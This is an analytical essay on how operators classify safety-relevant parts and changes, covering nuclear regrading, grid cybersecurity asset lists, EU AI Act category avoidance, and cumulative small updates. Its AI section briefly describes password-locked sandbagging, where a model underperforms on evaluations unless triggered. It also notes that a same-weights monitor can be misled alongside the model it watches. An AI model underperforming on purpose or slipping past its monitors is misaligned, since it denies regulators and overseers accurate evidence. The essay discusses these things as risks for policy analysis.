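The Finnish example is a plant at the construction-licence stage, and Helander compares whole systems, not individual parts. He lists 19 systems whose safety class looks too low for their importance, 14 of which have high importance. Several are easily overlooked support systems, such as the chilled-water supply for ventilation in all four safety trains. One, the medium-voltage power supply for normal operation, had no safety class.

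In Finland, an error in the risk model can waste money or leave a part in too low a class, but it will rarely weaken the treatment of a part that the fixed rules protect. American plants accept the risk that an error will weaken such treatment, in exchange for saving money and focusing more on what matters. Finnish plants give up those benefits. Helander favours grading in both directions, but with a model that covers every hazard and operating state. Finland requires such a model, whereas the American minimum covers only accidents that start inside the plant while it is at full power.

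### What the method takes for granted

Whether a part can be safely regraded depends on the risk model behind the grade, and the model leaves out many parts. The South Texas model covered about 1,200 components per reactor, of which 886 were in the systems under review. Those 886 made up about 4% of the roughly 21,500 components per reactor that the staff graded. The staff graded the rest by judgement, using five scored questions about each function, such as whether its loss could start an accident or disable another important system.

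In its defence, the plant said that judgement and the model gave the same rank to about 800 of the 886 components for which the two could be compared. The rest ranked higher on judgement. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the plant's risk modeller had used the model to draft the answers to two of the five questions. The plant also always took the higher of the two ranks, so cases like the water tank, where judgement gave the lower rank, may have been counted as agreement.

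Richard Barrett of the NRC staff told the committee that most parts missing from the model are left out because they hardly affect risk. He conceded that some can affect it strongly, and mentioned problems with the pressure boundary. NEI's defaults are a better reply. A safety-related part stays in RISC-1 unless the plant can justify moving it, and if the plant has only a rough screening study for fires or earthquakes, everything that the study relies on counts as significant. Known gaps therefore tend to keep grades high. But this protects only parts that were already safety-related, and an ordinary part that the model overlooks stays in RISC-4.

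The method also assumes that failures are independent, apart from the common causes that engineers put into the model. In the earlier example, two pumps that each fail once in 100 attempts are both out once in 10,000. If one failure in twenty has a cause that also disables the other pump, both are out about six times in 10,000. Within a system, the method accounts for this by using the separate RAW cut-off and assuming that identical parts fail together. NEI says models normally leave out common causes between systems because different designs and conditions make them negligible. Regrading may weaken that argument, since a plant that starts buying cheaper valves for ten systems could get the same bad batch in all ten. Raising all the failure rates at once captures some of this danger, but it still treats failures in different systems as independent.

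The method also assumes that lighter treatment will not make parts fail much more often. South Texas tested this by multiplying the failure rates of all its low-ranked modelled parts by ten. This raised the calculated core damage frequency, about 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ a year, by about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or roughly 2%. Barrett called this a powerful argument, provided that failure rates stayed within a factor of ten. The engineers thought they would, because the plant's fault-correction programme and a federal maintenance rule would catch any increase before it grew that large. However, the 2004 regulation lets plants drop most of that maintenance rule for low-graded parts.

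Monitoring can work for large groups of similar parts. Suppose a valve fails once in 1,000 tests and the plant tests it four times a year. If the failure rate rises fivefold, the plant will still see only one failure in 50 years. With 100 similar valves, it would see about two failures a year instead of one every two or three years, which someone would probably notice. Monitoring works badly for showing whether parts would survive an earthquake or a steam-filled room, because routine tests don't take place in those conditions. The special treatment was meant to cover exactly those conditions, and a RISC-3 part loses the evidence that it would work in them.

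Plants grade pipes and other parts that only hold pressure by the consequences of a break alone. As NRC's *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report* (2025) explains, the established method assumes that the part has already broken, so the grade stays the same even if lighter treatment makes a break more likely.

### Why AI has no equivalent

For AI, the completeness premise fails first. American reactors had more than 2,700 reactor-years of operation behind them by 2005, and engineers used that record to estimate how often accidents begin and parts fail. Frontier AI has no accepted failure-rate model, let alone a complete one. Without such a model, there is no estimate of the base risk to divide by, so nobody can calculate an FV or a RAW for an AI safeguard, or show that relaxing twenty safeguards would add only 2% to the risk.

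A developer can produce a ratio that resembles a RAW by switching off a filter, running a set of harmful requests, and finding that the model answers, for example, ten times as many of them. That ratio describes only the requests tested. It would carry over to the risk of serious harm only if the test matched what users and attackers will actually do, and if harm rose in proportion to the number of answers.

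Protections may also not be independent. If one copy of a model monitors another, both have the same weights, so an input that misleads one may well mislead the other. An engineer would want to know how often that happens before counting them as two protections.

An AI developer can use two of the nuclear checks without knowing how often a safeguard fails. It can assume that the safeguard has failed and grade it by what could follow, as nuclear plants do with pipes. It can also ask what protection would remain if the safeguard and everything else built on the same model failed at the same time. But reactor engineers use a risk model to estimate the consequences of a broken pipe, whereas an AI developer would have to rely on judgement.

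## What happens when organisations classify their own parts

An American reactor operator must get the NRC's approval for its grading method before it relaxes the treatment of any part. In other industries, operators have sometimes decided for themselves which parts count, using methods that nobody had to approve. The case against this is simple:

1. The operator chooses the category.
2. Putting something in the strict category brings costs and audits.
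3. Outsiders can't see what the operator left out.
4. Therefore the operator's list will be too short.

The first three statements show that the operator has a motive and an opportunity, but the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. Operators also lose money when their equipment fails, and many engineers would list a critical part whatever it cost. The North American power grid offers a test, because electricity companies there made their own lists under a common standard for several years.

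### The grid survey of 2008

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's mandatory standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. In January 2008 FERC approved eight cybersecurity standards. Under the first, CIP-002, each company devised its own method of assessing risk and used it to list its "critical assets", the facilities, systems and equipment whose loss or degradation would affect the reliability or operability of the grid. The company then listed its "critical cyber assets", the computers and networks essential to running the critical assets. The other seven standards, on matters such as staff training, physical security and recovery plans, protected the critical cyber assets, so a company that listed none had little more to do.

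NERC then asked companies to certify their own compliance for July to December 2008. Michael Assante (2009) reported the results in a letter to the industry, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*. Of the unaffiliated companies that responded, 31% had declared at least one critical asset and 23% at least one critical cyber asset. Only 29% of generation owners and operators and fewer than 63% of transmission owners had declared a critical asset.

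Assante, NERC's chief security officer, himself offered an innocent explanation. Most of the smaller companies registered with NERC owned nothing that deserved top priority, so a sensible standard would leave many of them with empty lists. Jon Wellinghoff (2009), then FERC's chairman, added in *2009 FERC Cybersecurity Letter* that the survey had given small companies the same weight as large ones with many more generating units. A figure of 29% would be correct if 29 companies out of 100 owned all the big power stations. Wellinghoff said it was unclear what share of the country's generating capacity the 29% represented, but he still found the results worrying.

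The explanation is weaker for transmission owners, since all of them own part of the high-voltage network and more than a third declared nothing critical. NERC (2011) reports that results from the following year's survey also varied by region. NERC was concerned that companies were applying the standard inconsistently, although regions may also differ in how many small companies they have.

Engineers had another honest reason for short lists. They design the grid to withstand the worst single failure, so few substations seem to matter if each is assumed to fail alone. Assante argued that this reasoning fails for cyber attacks, because an intruder could remotely reach every protective device in a substation, or in many substations, at once. The intruder could also misuse the equipment, which may do more damage than switching it off.

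The survey can't distinguish companies that were avoiding costs from companies that were using an old method in good faith. Both kinds of company produce short lists, but stricter audits would do little to change the mind of an engineer who sincerely believes that no single substation is critical.

### Choice, cost and secrecy

The grid companies chose their own categories. Wellinghoff told Congress that the standards left them "significant discretion". The companies also influenced the rules, because a new standard needed a two-thirds vote in an industry ballot before it could reach FERC, which could send it back but not rewrite it. FERC ordered NERC in 2008 to add outside review of the companies' lists and was still asking for it in 2011.

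Listing a computer brought it under seven more standards, while leaving it out exposed the company to the cost of an attack. But much of the cost of a blackout falls on customers and neighbouring companies. FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2011) pointed out that one company's weak method can put more careful companies' equipment at risk. A company could therefore weigh its own costs correctly and still list too few computers.

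From July 2009, NERC's auditors could examine the lists, so omissions were not hidden from everyone, but the penalty scheme had a gap. It had a "severe" level for a company that failed to produce even an empty list, but no level for leaving a critical asset off the list. On paper, a company was therefore better off producing an empty list than none. FERC objected that failing to identify a critical asset was the most important failure, because every later protection depended on the list, and proposed requiring NERC to add penalty levels for it.

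### Starting from an empty list or a full one

Assante thought that some companies had used an "add in" approach, in which they assumed that nothing was critical and then looked for exceptions. He suggested that a "rule out" approach might work better, where a company would assume that every asset was critical until it had shown otherwise.

Suppose a company owns 40 substations and considers three of them critical. With the add-in approach, its record may list those three and nothing about the other 37. The rule-out approach makes the company record a reason for excluding each of the 37, which an auditor can challenge. The company also has to consider every substation, so it is less likely to miss one.

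This takes more work, and some of the 37 reasons will be boilerplate. The company also still makes the decision, so an engineer who believes that the grid can survive the loss of any one substation could give that as the reason for ruling out all 40. An auditor would at least see the faulty reason, which a list of only the included substations would have hidden.

Reactor regrading mixes the two approaches, with rule-out for safety-related parts and add-in for the rest.

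Assante could only ask companies to look again. NERC later reviewed the methods of companies of many sizes and concluded that the methods "generally do not adequately identify all Critical Assets". This is better evidence than the survey because the reviewers looked at how companies had made their decisions as well as how many assets they had declared, but it doesn't show why the methods fell short.

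### Bright-line criteria

In February 2011 NERC proposed a new version of the standard, CIP-002-4, which replaced the companies' own methods with 17 fixed, or "bright-line", criteria. For example, a power station counted as critical if its units could together produce at least 1,500 megawatts. So did any transmission facility operating at 500 kilovolts (kV) or more.

FERC compared what companies had listed with what the criteria would capture:

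| | Companies' own methods | Bright-line criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Substations of 500 kV and above | 270 | 437 |
| Share of substations of 300 kV and above | 50% | 70% |
| Control centres | 425 | 553 |

The criteria make every 500 kV substation critical, so companies using their own methods had listed only about three in five of the most powerful substations on the grid. However, the old and new figures come from different surveys, and FERC staff had questioned one of NERC's earlier surveys because it relied on assumptions that were not in the proposed criteria. A longer list is also not necessarily more accurate, because a company could agree that it owned a 500 kV substation and still deny that the grid depended on it.

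NERC's data suggested that fewer generators and blackstart units would have critical cyber assets under the fixed criteria. (A blackstart unit can start without outside power and so help restart the grid after a blackout.) The criteria also captured less generation below 300 megavolt-amperes, a measure of generator size. Some companies had therefore listed equipment that the criteria would leave out, even though listing it cost them money. This counts against the argument that operators will always list too little.

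The fixed criteria also applied only to the first list. A computer at a critical asset still had to pass a second test, which depended mainly on whether outsiders could reach it through a network or a dial-up line. The survey found 507 blackstart units that would count as critical, but more than half of them (273) had no critical cyber assets, so they would have had nothing on the list that triggered the other security standards. Many of these units may have had no connected computers.

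FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012) approved the criteria.

### Objections to fixed criteria

A company can arrange its equipment to stay below a threshold. Suppose a power station has four 500-megawatt units that share one control system. Under CIP-002-4, that system could be a critical cyber asset, because an attacker who took it over could cut off 2,000 megawatts within 15 minutes. If the company splits it into two systems that control two units each, an attacker who took over one could cut off at most 1,000 megawatts, so neither system would count as a critical cyber asset.

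This is partly a real improvement, since a fault in one system now stops only half the station. But if both systems run the same software and use the same weak password, an attacker can take over both. The company avoids all of the requirements even though it has removed only part of the risk.

FERC worried that attackers could use the public criteria to work out which equipment has no mandatory protection. It also asked whether companies could still list important assets that fell below the thresholds.

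Fixed criteria can also include too much, such as a high-voltage substation in a part of the grid where its loss would matter little. Exceptions can fix this, but they require the judgement that the criteria were supposed to remove. Some of the 17 criteria already depended on judgement. One covered any generator that a regional planner designated as necessary to avoid serious harm to the grid. The ISO/RTO Council (2011), which represents grid operators, wanted more guidance on this criterion so that everyone would apply it the same way. Such a criterion may still be better than leaving the choice to the generator's owner, because the planner doesn't pay for the extra security.

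Criteria become outdated as well. Voltage and megawatts indicate how much electricity an asset handles, but an attacker may care more about what its computers connect to. After several well-known computer intrusions in 2010 and 2011, FERC argued that how a computer is classified should depend on its connections and on the harm it could do to the whole grid. A small substation with a trusted link to a control room could matter more than a large isolated one.

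### The three tiers

Later versions of CIP-002 replaced the single line with three tiers, and companies rate their computer systems as high, medium or low impact. FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026) approved the newest version in March. CIP-002-8 will take effect with a companion set of standards, which start on 1 April 2028 according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

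The new version changes how companies rate control centres that run transmission lines. Each line gets points according to its voltage, and a control centre whose lines reach 6,000 points in total generally gets the medium rating. NERC based this threshold on a field test of 22 companies, some above it and some below. In a range of scenarios, none of them affected the grid seriously enough to merit a medium rating. This suggests that 6,000 is not too high, but is only weak evidence that it is the right number. Some of the companies above the threshold apparently didn't need the medium rating, though an exclusion for local systems that mainly serve their own customers may cover them.

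NERC also rewrote the definition of "control centre", because companies had confused having control with having authority. Under the new definition, a transmission owner has a control centre if it can remotely operate equipment at two or more locations. Owners will find it harder to avoid the category by pointing out that another company gives the orders.

The bottom tier matters most for the argument about short lists. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) describes it as a catch-all for systems that don't qualify for a higher one. A company can still rate a system too low, but the system then keeps some protection. This is close to the rule-out approach, except that systems are given lighter requirements instead of being excluded.

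The requirements for the low tier have also become stricter. In 2023 FERC approved controls on the remote access that outside suppliers have to low-impact systems. In March 2026 it approved a further standard, CIP-003-11, to strengthen the protection of these systems, because it was concerned about a coordinated attack using many of them in different places (FERC, 2026). That is very close to the danger Assante described in 2009, 17 years before the standard was approved.

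### Staying outside the AI Act's categories

The EU's AI Act gives companies similar reasons to avoid its stricter categories. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. They use the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, in which a company obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They describe three ways of doing this:

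- **Leaving the law's scope.** A company puts a human reviewer between its AI and the final decision, and then argues that the product is not autonomous enough to count as an AI system. The reviewer may approve whatever the AI recommends.
- **Using an exemption.** A company presents commercial work as scientific research, which the Act exempts. The paper compares this to Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from whaling limits.
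- **Choosing a lighter category.** A company sells a teaching product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools, because AI systems intended for education can be high-risk.

The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs extra safeguards, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Yew and colleagues suggest that a developer could use a large model to train a smaller one that stays below this threshold but performs nearly as well, or could spread the training over many devices so that the total is hard to measure. Both tactics resemble splitting the power station's control system to avoid a threshold, except that a smaller model may be just as capable as a larger one, so the developer might not reduce the risk at all.

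A developer can also make a model look weaker than it is. It might choose tests on which the model does badly, or train the model to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers have shown that the password method can work. It resembles the software Volkswagen used to reduce its cars' emissions during official tests.

Most of this is conjecture about what companies will do. The researchers included only behaviour that was lawful, contrary to the Act's purpose and profitable, and they acknowledged finding little documentation of it in practice. Courts had not yet interpreted the Act, and some of the strategies may fail when they do. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 already reject one version of the human-reviewer argument. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, human involvement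 does not by itself exempt a system from the high-risk category if its intended purpose is on the list. But the guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

Regulators will probably find category avoidance harder to detect in AI than on the grid. An inspector can check a substation's voltage without relying on the owner's account of its purpose, whereas much of the AI Act depends on a system's intended purpose, which the provider determines.

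### The self-assessed exemption

The AI Act's exemption for listed uses that pose no significant risk, in Article 6(3), lets providers classify their own systems openly. With some exceptions, a system qualifies if it is intended for any one of four things:

- performing a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement;
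- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make.

A program that finds duplicate job applications could qualify for the exemption under the first condition, but one that ranks the applicants would not. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption may be narrower than many providers expect.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that providers should no longer have to register exempted systems in an EU database. Its draft recital, reproduced in Fernández Hernández's *Modificacion del RIA* (2025), called registration "a disproportionate compliance burden" for systems that do not pose a significant risk. This reasoning is circular, because the only evidence that a system poses no significant risk may be the provider's own assessment. The register also helps outsiders find the assessments that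 deserve checking. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, two EU data protection bodies objected that the change would undermine accountability and public trust.

In the 2026 amendments, the European Union kept registration, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but deleted two items from the form: the countries where the system is available and a short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. The entry still names the condition that the provider relies on, and national authorities should be able to request the full assessment.

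Dropping the summary probably saves providers very little work, since they must write the full assessment anyway. The loss to outsiders is greater, because a journalist or a competitor can now see that a company claims its hiring software performs a "narrow procedural task", but not why. Authorities also have less information when they decide which assessments to request.

Even so, the arrangement is better than the grid's original one. A system on the list is treated as high-risk unless the provider states in writing, under its own name, that it is not. But a provider that decides its system's purpose falls outside the listed uses has no exemption to claim and nothing to register.

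## When a change counts as safety-relevant

The grid companies' lists and the AI Act's exemptions describe a system as it was when someone classified it, and a later change can make that description wrong. A change is safety-relevant if it could materially alter the risk of serious harm, or if it removes an assumption behind an existing classification. The size and cost of a change are poor guides to whether it is safety-relevant. In the chemical plant described earlier, the engineers had to regrade a part after the plant cancelled some night rounds, but not after it replaced the main pump.

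Some kinds of work normally go ahead without a full review:

- Routine maintenance returns a part to its recorded condition.
- A like-for-like replacement matches the old part in every property that the safety analysis relies on. Doing the same job in the same space is not enough.
- A change planned in advance may well affect safety, but someone has already assessed it and set limits on it.

Organisations have an incentive to stretch these categories. Replies to comments on guidance for American reactors, published by the NRC, narrowed what plants could treat as maintenance. Connecting new equipment to a safety bus (a circuit that powers safety equipment) or adopting a new fuel design would not qualify, because the work would not return the plant to its old condition, even if maintenance staff did it during an ordinary shutdown.

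### The reactor test

American reactor operators may make many changes without asking the NRC first. Section 50.59 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, sets the conditions. It defines a "change" as anything that affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. Rewriting a procedure or redoing a calculation can therefore count as a change, even if the plant itself stays the same.

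The operator needs a licence amendment if the change alters the technical specifications, which are operating limits attached to the licence. It also needs one if the change meets any of eight criteria, which come down to these:

- more than a minimal increase in the frequency or the consequences of an accident that the plant's safety report already covers;
- more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction of equipment important to safety;
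- the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new result;
- exceeding or altering a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
- a departure from the method of evaluation used in the safety analysis.

The test determines who must approve a change, not whether the change is safe. A more accurate calculation method can require an amendment because the NRC has not approved it for that use, while a change that makes the plant slightly worse can go ahead without one. The operator does the evaluation, keeps it on file and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months, so the agency often learns of a change after it has been made. Three of the eight criteria depend on the phrase "important to safety", which the NRC has declined to define.

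### The railway criteria

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) covers technical, operational and organisational changes to railways. Where a country has no rule of its own, the company making the change decides whether it affects safety. If it does, the company judges by expert opinion whether the change is significant, using six criteria:

1. **Failure consequence:** the credible worst case if the system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it.
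2. **Novelty:** what is new to the railway industry, and also what is new to this company.
3. **Complexity** of the change.
4. **Monitoring:** whether the company would be unable to watch the changed system throughout its life and step in.
5. **Reversibility:** whether the company would be unable to go back to the old system.
6. **Additionality:** the change taken together with all recent safety-related changes to the same system that nobody judged significant.

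A significant change goes through a formal risk process, and an independent body assesses how well the company carried it out. For other changes, the European Commission (2013) lets the company apply its own safety method, provided it documents the reasons for its decision.

Reactor operators have to estimate how much a change will raise a known risk. The railway criteria are more useful when nobody can make that estimate, because several of them concern how badly the company could be mistaken and whether it could notice and recover, which makes them a better model for AI. But the regulation gives no scores or cut-offs, so two competent companies could reach different answers about the same change. The independent assessor is also involved only after the company has judged its own change significant, so the company has the same conflict of interest as the grid operators who listed their own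 critical assets.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get approval for future changes to AI software when they first apply to sell it. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely impact. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The guidance is non-binding, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes, but the plans themselves have a basis in statute.

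FDA slides from January 2025, on the previous version of the guidance, describe an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the software to work faster, as long as accuracy does not fall below a set level. The manufacturer makes the software 20% faster and finds its performance statistically equivalent to the original, so it does not need a new application. It would need one to use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan did not mention doses and the change could significantly affect safety.

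The FDA wants plans to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and all must stay within the device's intended use. Changing the plan generally requires a new application. Otherwise a manufacturer could get approval for a modest plan and widen it later.

This arrangement moves the difficult judgement to the beginning, when the regulator still has the most influence, but it works only for changes someone can foresee. A manufacturer can promise to retrain on new scans from the same type of machine, but it can hardly write an acceptance test for an ability it doesn't yet know a future model will have.

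### Substantial modification

The EU's AI Act also lets providers plan changes in advance. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes such a modification as the point at which the updated system legally becomes a new one. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

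The word "affects" is vague. Retraining that improves accuracy for most patients but worsens it for a few affects compliance in some sense, even if every average stays above the minimum. The provider must also know what has changed, which is difficult when its product runs on another company's model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), based on work with a bank's developers and compliance staff, reports that such providers may struggle to get the technical information they need, both before and after launch.

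A separate rule covers general-purpose models. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said that a company modifying someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company's duties then cover only its modification. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently reach this threshold.

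A threshold like this is easy to apply and keeps small businesses from taking on duties meant for large developers. But it measures effort, and a company can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. The guideline is best understood as a rule about who counts as a model's provider, not as a test of safety relevance. It also doesn't settle whether a high-risk system built on the modified model has undergone a substantial modification.

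The four rules differ most in what they compare a change with:

| Rule | Point of comparison | Who judges each change | Earlier small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor test | The plant as last updated | The operator | Absorbed into the baseline |
| Railway criteria | The system before the change | The company making the change | Counted if recent and never judged significant |
| Medical-device plan | The device with no modifications | The manufacturer, under a plan the FDA has authorised | Assessed together in the plan |
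| AI Act, high-risk systems | The legal requirements and the assessed purpose | The provider, in the first instance | Not mentioned in the definition |

### San Onofre

Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its two San Onofre reactors between 2009 and 2011. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them. The tubes are part of the reactor coolant pressure boundary, so they are safety-related.

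Edison meant to do the project under section 50.59, as an Edison engineer and one from the manufacturer, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, wrote in *Nuclear Engineering International* in January 2012. Their article called the new units "like-for-like" and said the companies had designed them to match the old ones in form, fit and function. Edison asked the NRC to approve some related changes to the technical specifications, but not the new design as a whole. But each new unit had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350. The tubes were made of a different alloy and had different supports, and the new design omitted a central supporting column.

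On 31 January 2012, a steam generator tube in Unit 3 leaked after less than a year of service. Tubes had been vibrating and rubbing against each other, and eight failed pressure tests. In July, an NRC inspection team reported that Mitsubishi's computer model had underestimated the speed of the steam and water inside the generators by a factor of three to four. Edison permanently closed both reactors in June 2013.

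The NRC team concluded that Edison had put the major design changes through the 50.59 process appropriately, which counts against the obvious explanation that Edison passed off a new design as a spare part. The team left open whether the company had properly judged two changes in calculation method, which fall under the last of the eight criteria. The technical judgement behind the classification failed. An operator can rule out more than a minimal increase in tube malfunctions only if its vibration analysis is sound, and the analysis here was not. Matching the old units' function also revealed little about new ways in which the tubes might fail.

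According to Mitsubishi's own investigation, its designers had considered changes that would have reduced the steam around the tubes. One difficulty they noted was that such changes might make the design harder to justify under section 50.59. Edison denied that it had rejected safety improvements to avoid a review, and blamed Mitsubishi's modelling. The NRC cited Edison for failing to check the design adequately. In 2014 the NRC's inspector general criticised the agency for missing opportunities to find weaknesses in Edison's evaluation.

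A licence amendment might not have prevented the leak. NRC reviewers would have looked at the design before installation, but they might have accepted the same faulty flow figures. The railway criteria would at least have made it hard to call the project insignificant, because a burst tube can release radioactive material and Edison had to cut through the containment building to install the units, which made the change very hard to reverse.

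### MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

According to the US House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, Boeing staff noted in 2013 that emphasising MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. The description had some basis, because speed trim also moved the stabiliser automatically. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not make MCAS a focus of certification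 because Boeing had presented it as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions.

In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The original version activated only when both the nose angle and the g-force were high. The revised version no longer required a high g-force, so a single faulty angle sensor could activate it. Boeing also raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. FAA flight-test staff knew about the revision, but the inspector general reported that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not know about it.

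Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing's classification of MCAS failed at two steps. First, Boeing judged MCAS's novelty by its resemblance to an existing system rather than by what it could do to the aircraft. Second, Boeing did not effectively revisit the classification after the 2016 revision. It did consider the hazard, but rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". That rating assumed pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. The House committee concluded that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny.

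In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through unconnected groups, which made the system's full effect hard to see. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. By then, Congress had passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose more about systems that can act without the pilot.

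### Twenty updates of 2%

MCAS changed greatly in one revision. A system that changes slightly many times is a harder case. Suppose a company requires a full review of any update that removes more than 5% of a safety margin. It then makes twenty updates, each of which removes 2% of the remaining margin. None of them requires a full review, but together they remove about a third of the original margin, since 0.98^20 is about 0.67.

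| Updates made | Margin left | Loss since the previous version | Loss since the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 2% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 94.1% | 2% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 81.7% | 2% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 66.8% | 2% | 33.2% |

The company was wrong to compare each version with the one before. Under additionality, it must add the earlier, insignificant changes to the new one. The total reaches 5.9% with the third update, which therefore goes to full review.

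This doesn't guarantee that the margin survives. The railway criterion counts only changes that nobody judged significant, so the count can restart once the third update has been reviewed. The company would then hold reviews at updates 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. If the reviewers approved the update each time, the margin would still end at 67%. People would have decided to accept the loss, which is better than nobody noticing it, but a company that wants to keep the margin also needs a fixed floor. A medical-device plan can set one. If the plan allows no version to fall below 95% of the original margin, the third update fails.

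The reactor test is more exposed to this problem. Under Section 50.59, changes that the plant has already evaluated count as part of its safety report even before the next formal update, so the operator compares each proposal with a baseline that includes the earlier ones. The NRC (1999) introduced the phrase "more than a minimal increase" in a revision. Under the industry's guidance, an increase in radiation dose is minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the gap between the calculated dose and the legal limit. Twenty increases of the maximum size in a row would leave 12% of the original gap. The guidance also sets a lower cap on doses for particular accidents, which would usually stop the sequence earlier.

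A provider under the AI Act could make all twenty updates without triggering a new assessment, provided that the system still met the legal requirements at the end. The Act therefore allows a system to get worse until it only just meets the minimum. That may be acceptable if the minimum is well chosen and measurable, but for many of the Act's requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, it is neither well chosen nor measurable.

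The railway rule doesn't say how old a "recent" change can be. It also counts changes to "the system under assessment", which can be any part of the railway that the company is changing. A company that spread twenty changes over twenty small systems might never have two to add together, even if all of them weakened the same protection. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI classify more broadly. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), they treat several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or outputs materially influence a decision about a person, so that providers cannot avoid the rules by splitting up a product.

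Small losses can also go undetected. Suppose the margin is the share of harmful requests that an AI product's filter blocks, and the first update lowers it from 90% to 88.2%. If the company tests each version on 1,000 fresh requests, chance alone will typically shift the difference between two results by about 1.3 percentage points, so the company could easily dismiss the fall as noise. By the twentieth update, the filter blocks only 60%. A test of the same size would clearly show this decline, but only if somebody compared the result with the original version's.

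### Whether it is still the same system

The arithmetic above resembles the philosophical puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its planks have been replaced one at a time. This matters in practice because a safety assessment applies to a particular system, and after enough changes the system in use may no longer be the one the assessors examined.

Ferrario gives an example from a hospital emergency department, where an AI system sorts patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make their own changes without the provider's direct oversight. The provider insists it is the same system, but many of the clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

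Ferrario argues that an AI system remains the same system if its function, the commitments it must satisfy (on accuracy, fairness and so on) and how well it satisfies them stay the same. By that standard, the hospital's system has probably become a different one, because the fairness constraints and the explanations changed its commitments. It would have remained the same only if the provider had planned for these changes and the system's performance had held up well enough.

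This is more useful than asking whether the code or the weights have changed, since they always have. The third condition is difficult to apply. If "how well" must stay exactly the same, almost every update creates a new system. If a small difference is allowed, each version can match the one before it even though version 20 doesn't match version 1. The simplest solution, which additionality points to, is to compare every version with the one that was assessed. Ferrario presents the framework as a conceptual tool for auditors and does not test it on real updates.

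The provider in the example has also sold the system to twelve institutions. If several make local changes, there may soon be as many as twelve different systems with the same name and certificate. An incident at one hospital might then be poor evidence of the risk at another. Ferrario argues that the AI Act has no test of its own for deciding when two copies count as the same system, and mostly leaves this to sector rules and technical standards.

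A permitted change can still be dangerous to the people relying on the system. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses what happens when a system gives a different answer to the same input after an update and its users can't tell why. Doctors learn from experience when to trust a tool and when to check it. After an update, that experience may be out of date, even if the tool is better on average. If the safety case assumes that doctors will catch the tool's mistakes, the update has weakened that safeguard even though it changed only the tool.

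The paper's remedy is a lower threshold for telling users about a change than for reassessing the system. But announcing every update would overwhelm users, and a clinician in the middle of an emergency will not read release notes. Someone still has to decide which changes are material for which users, and often only the provider will have the data to do so.

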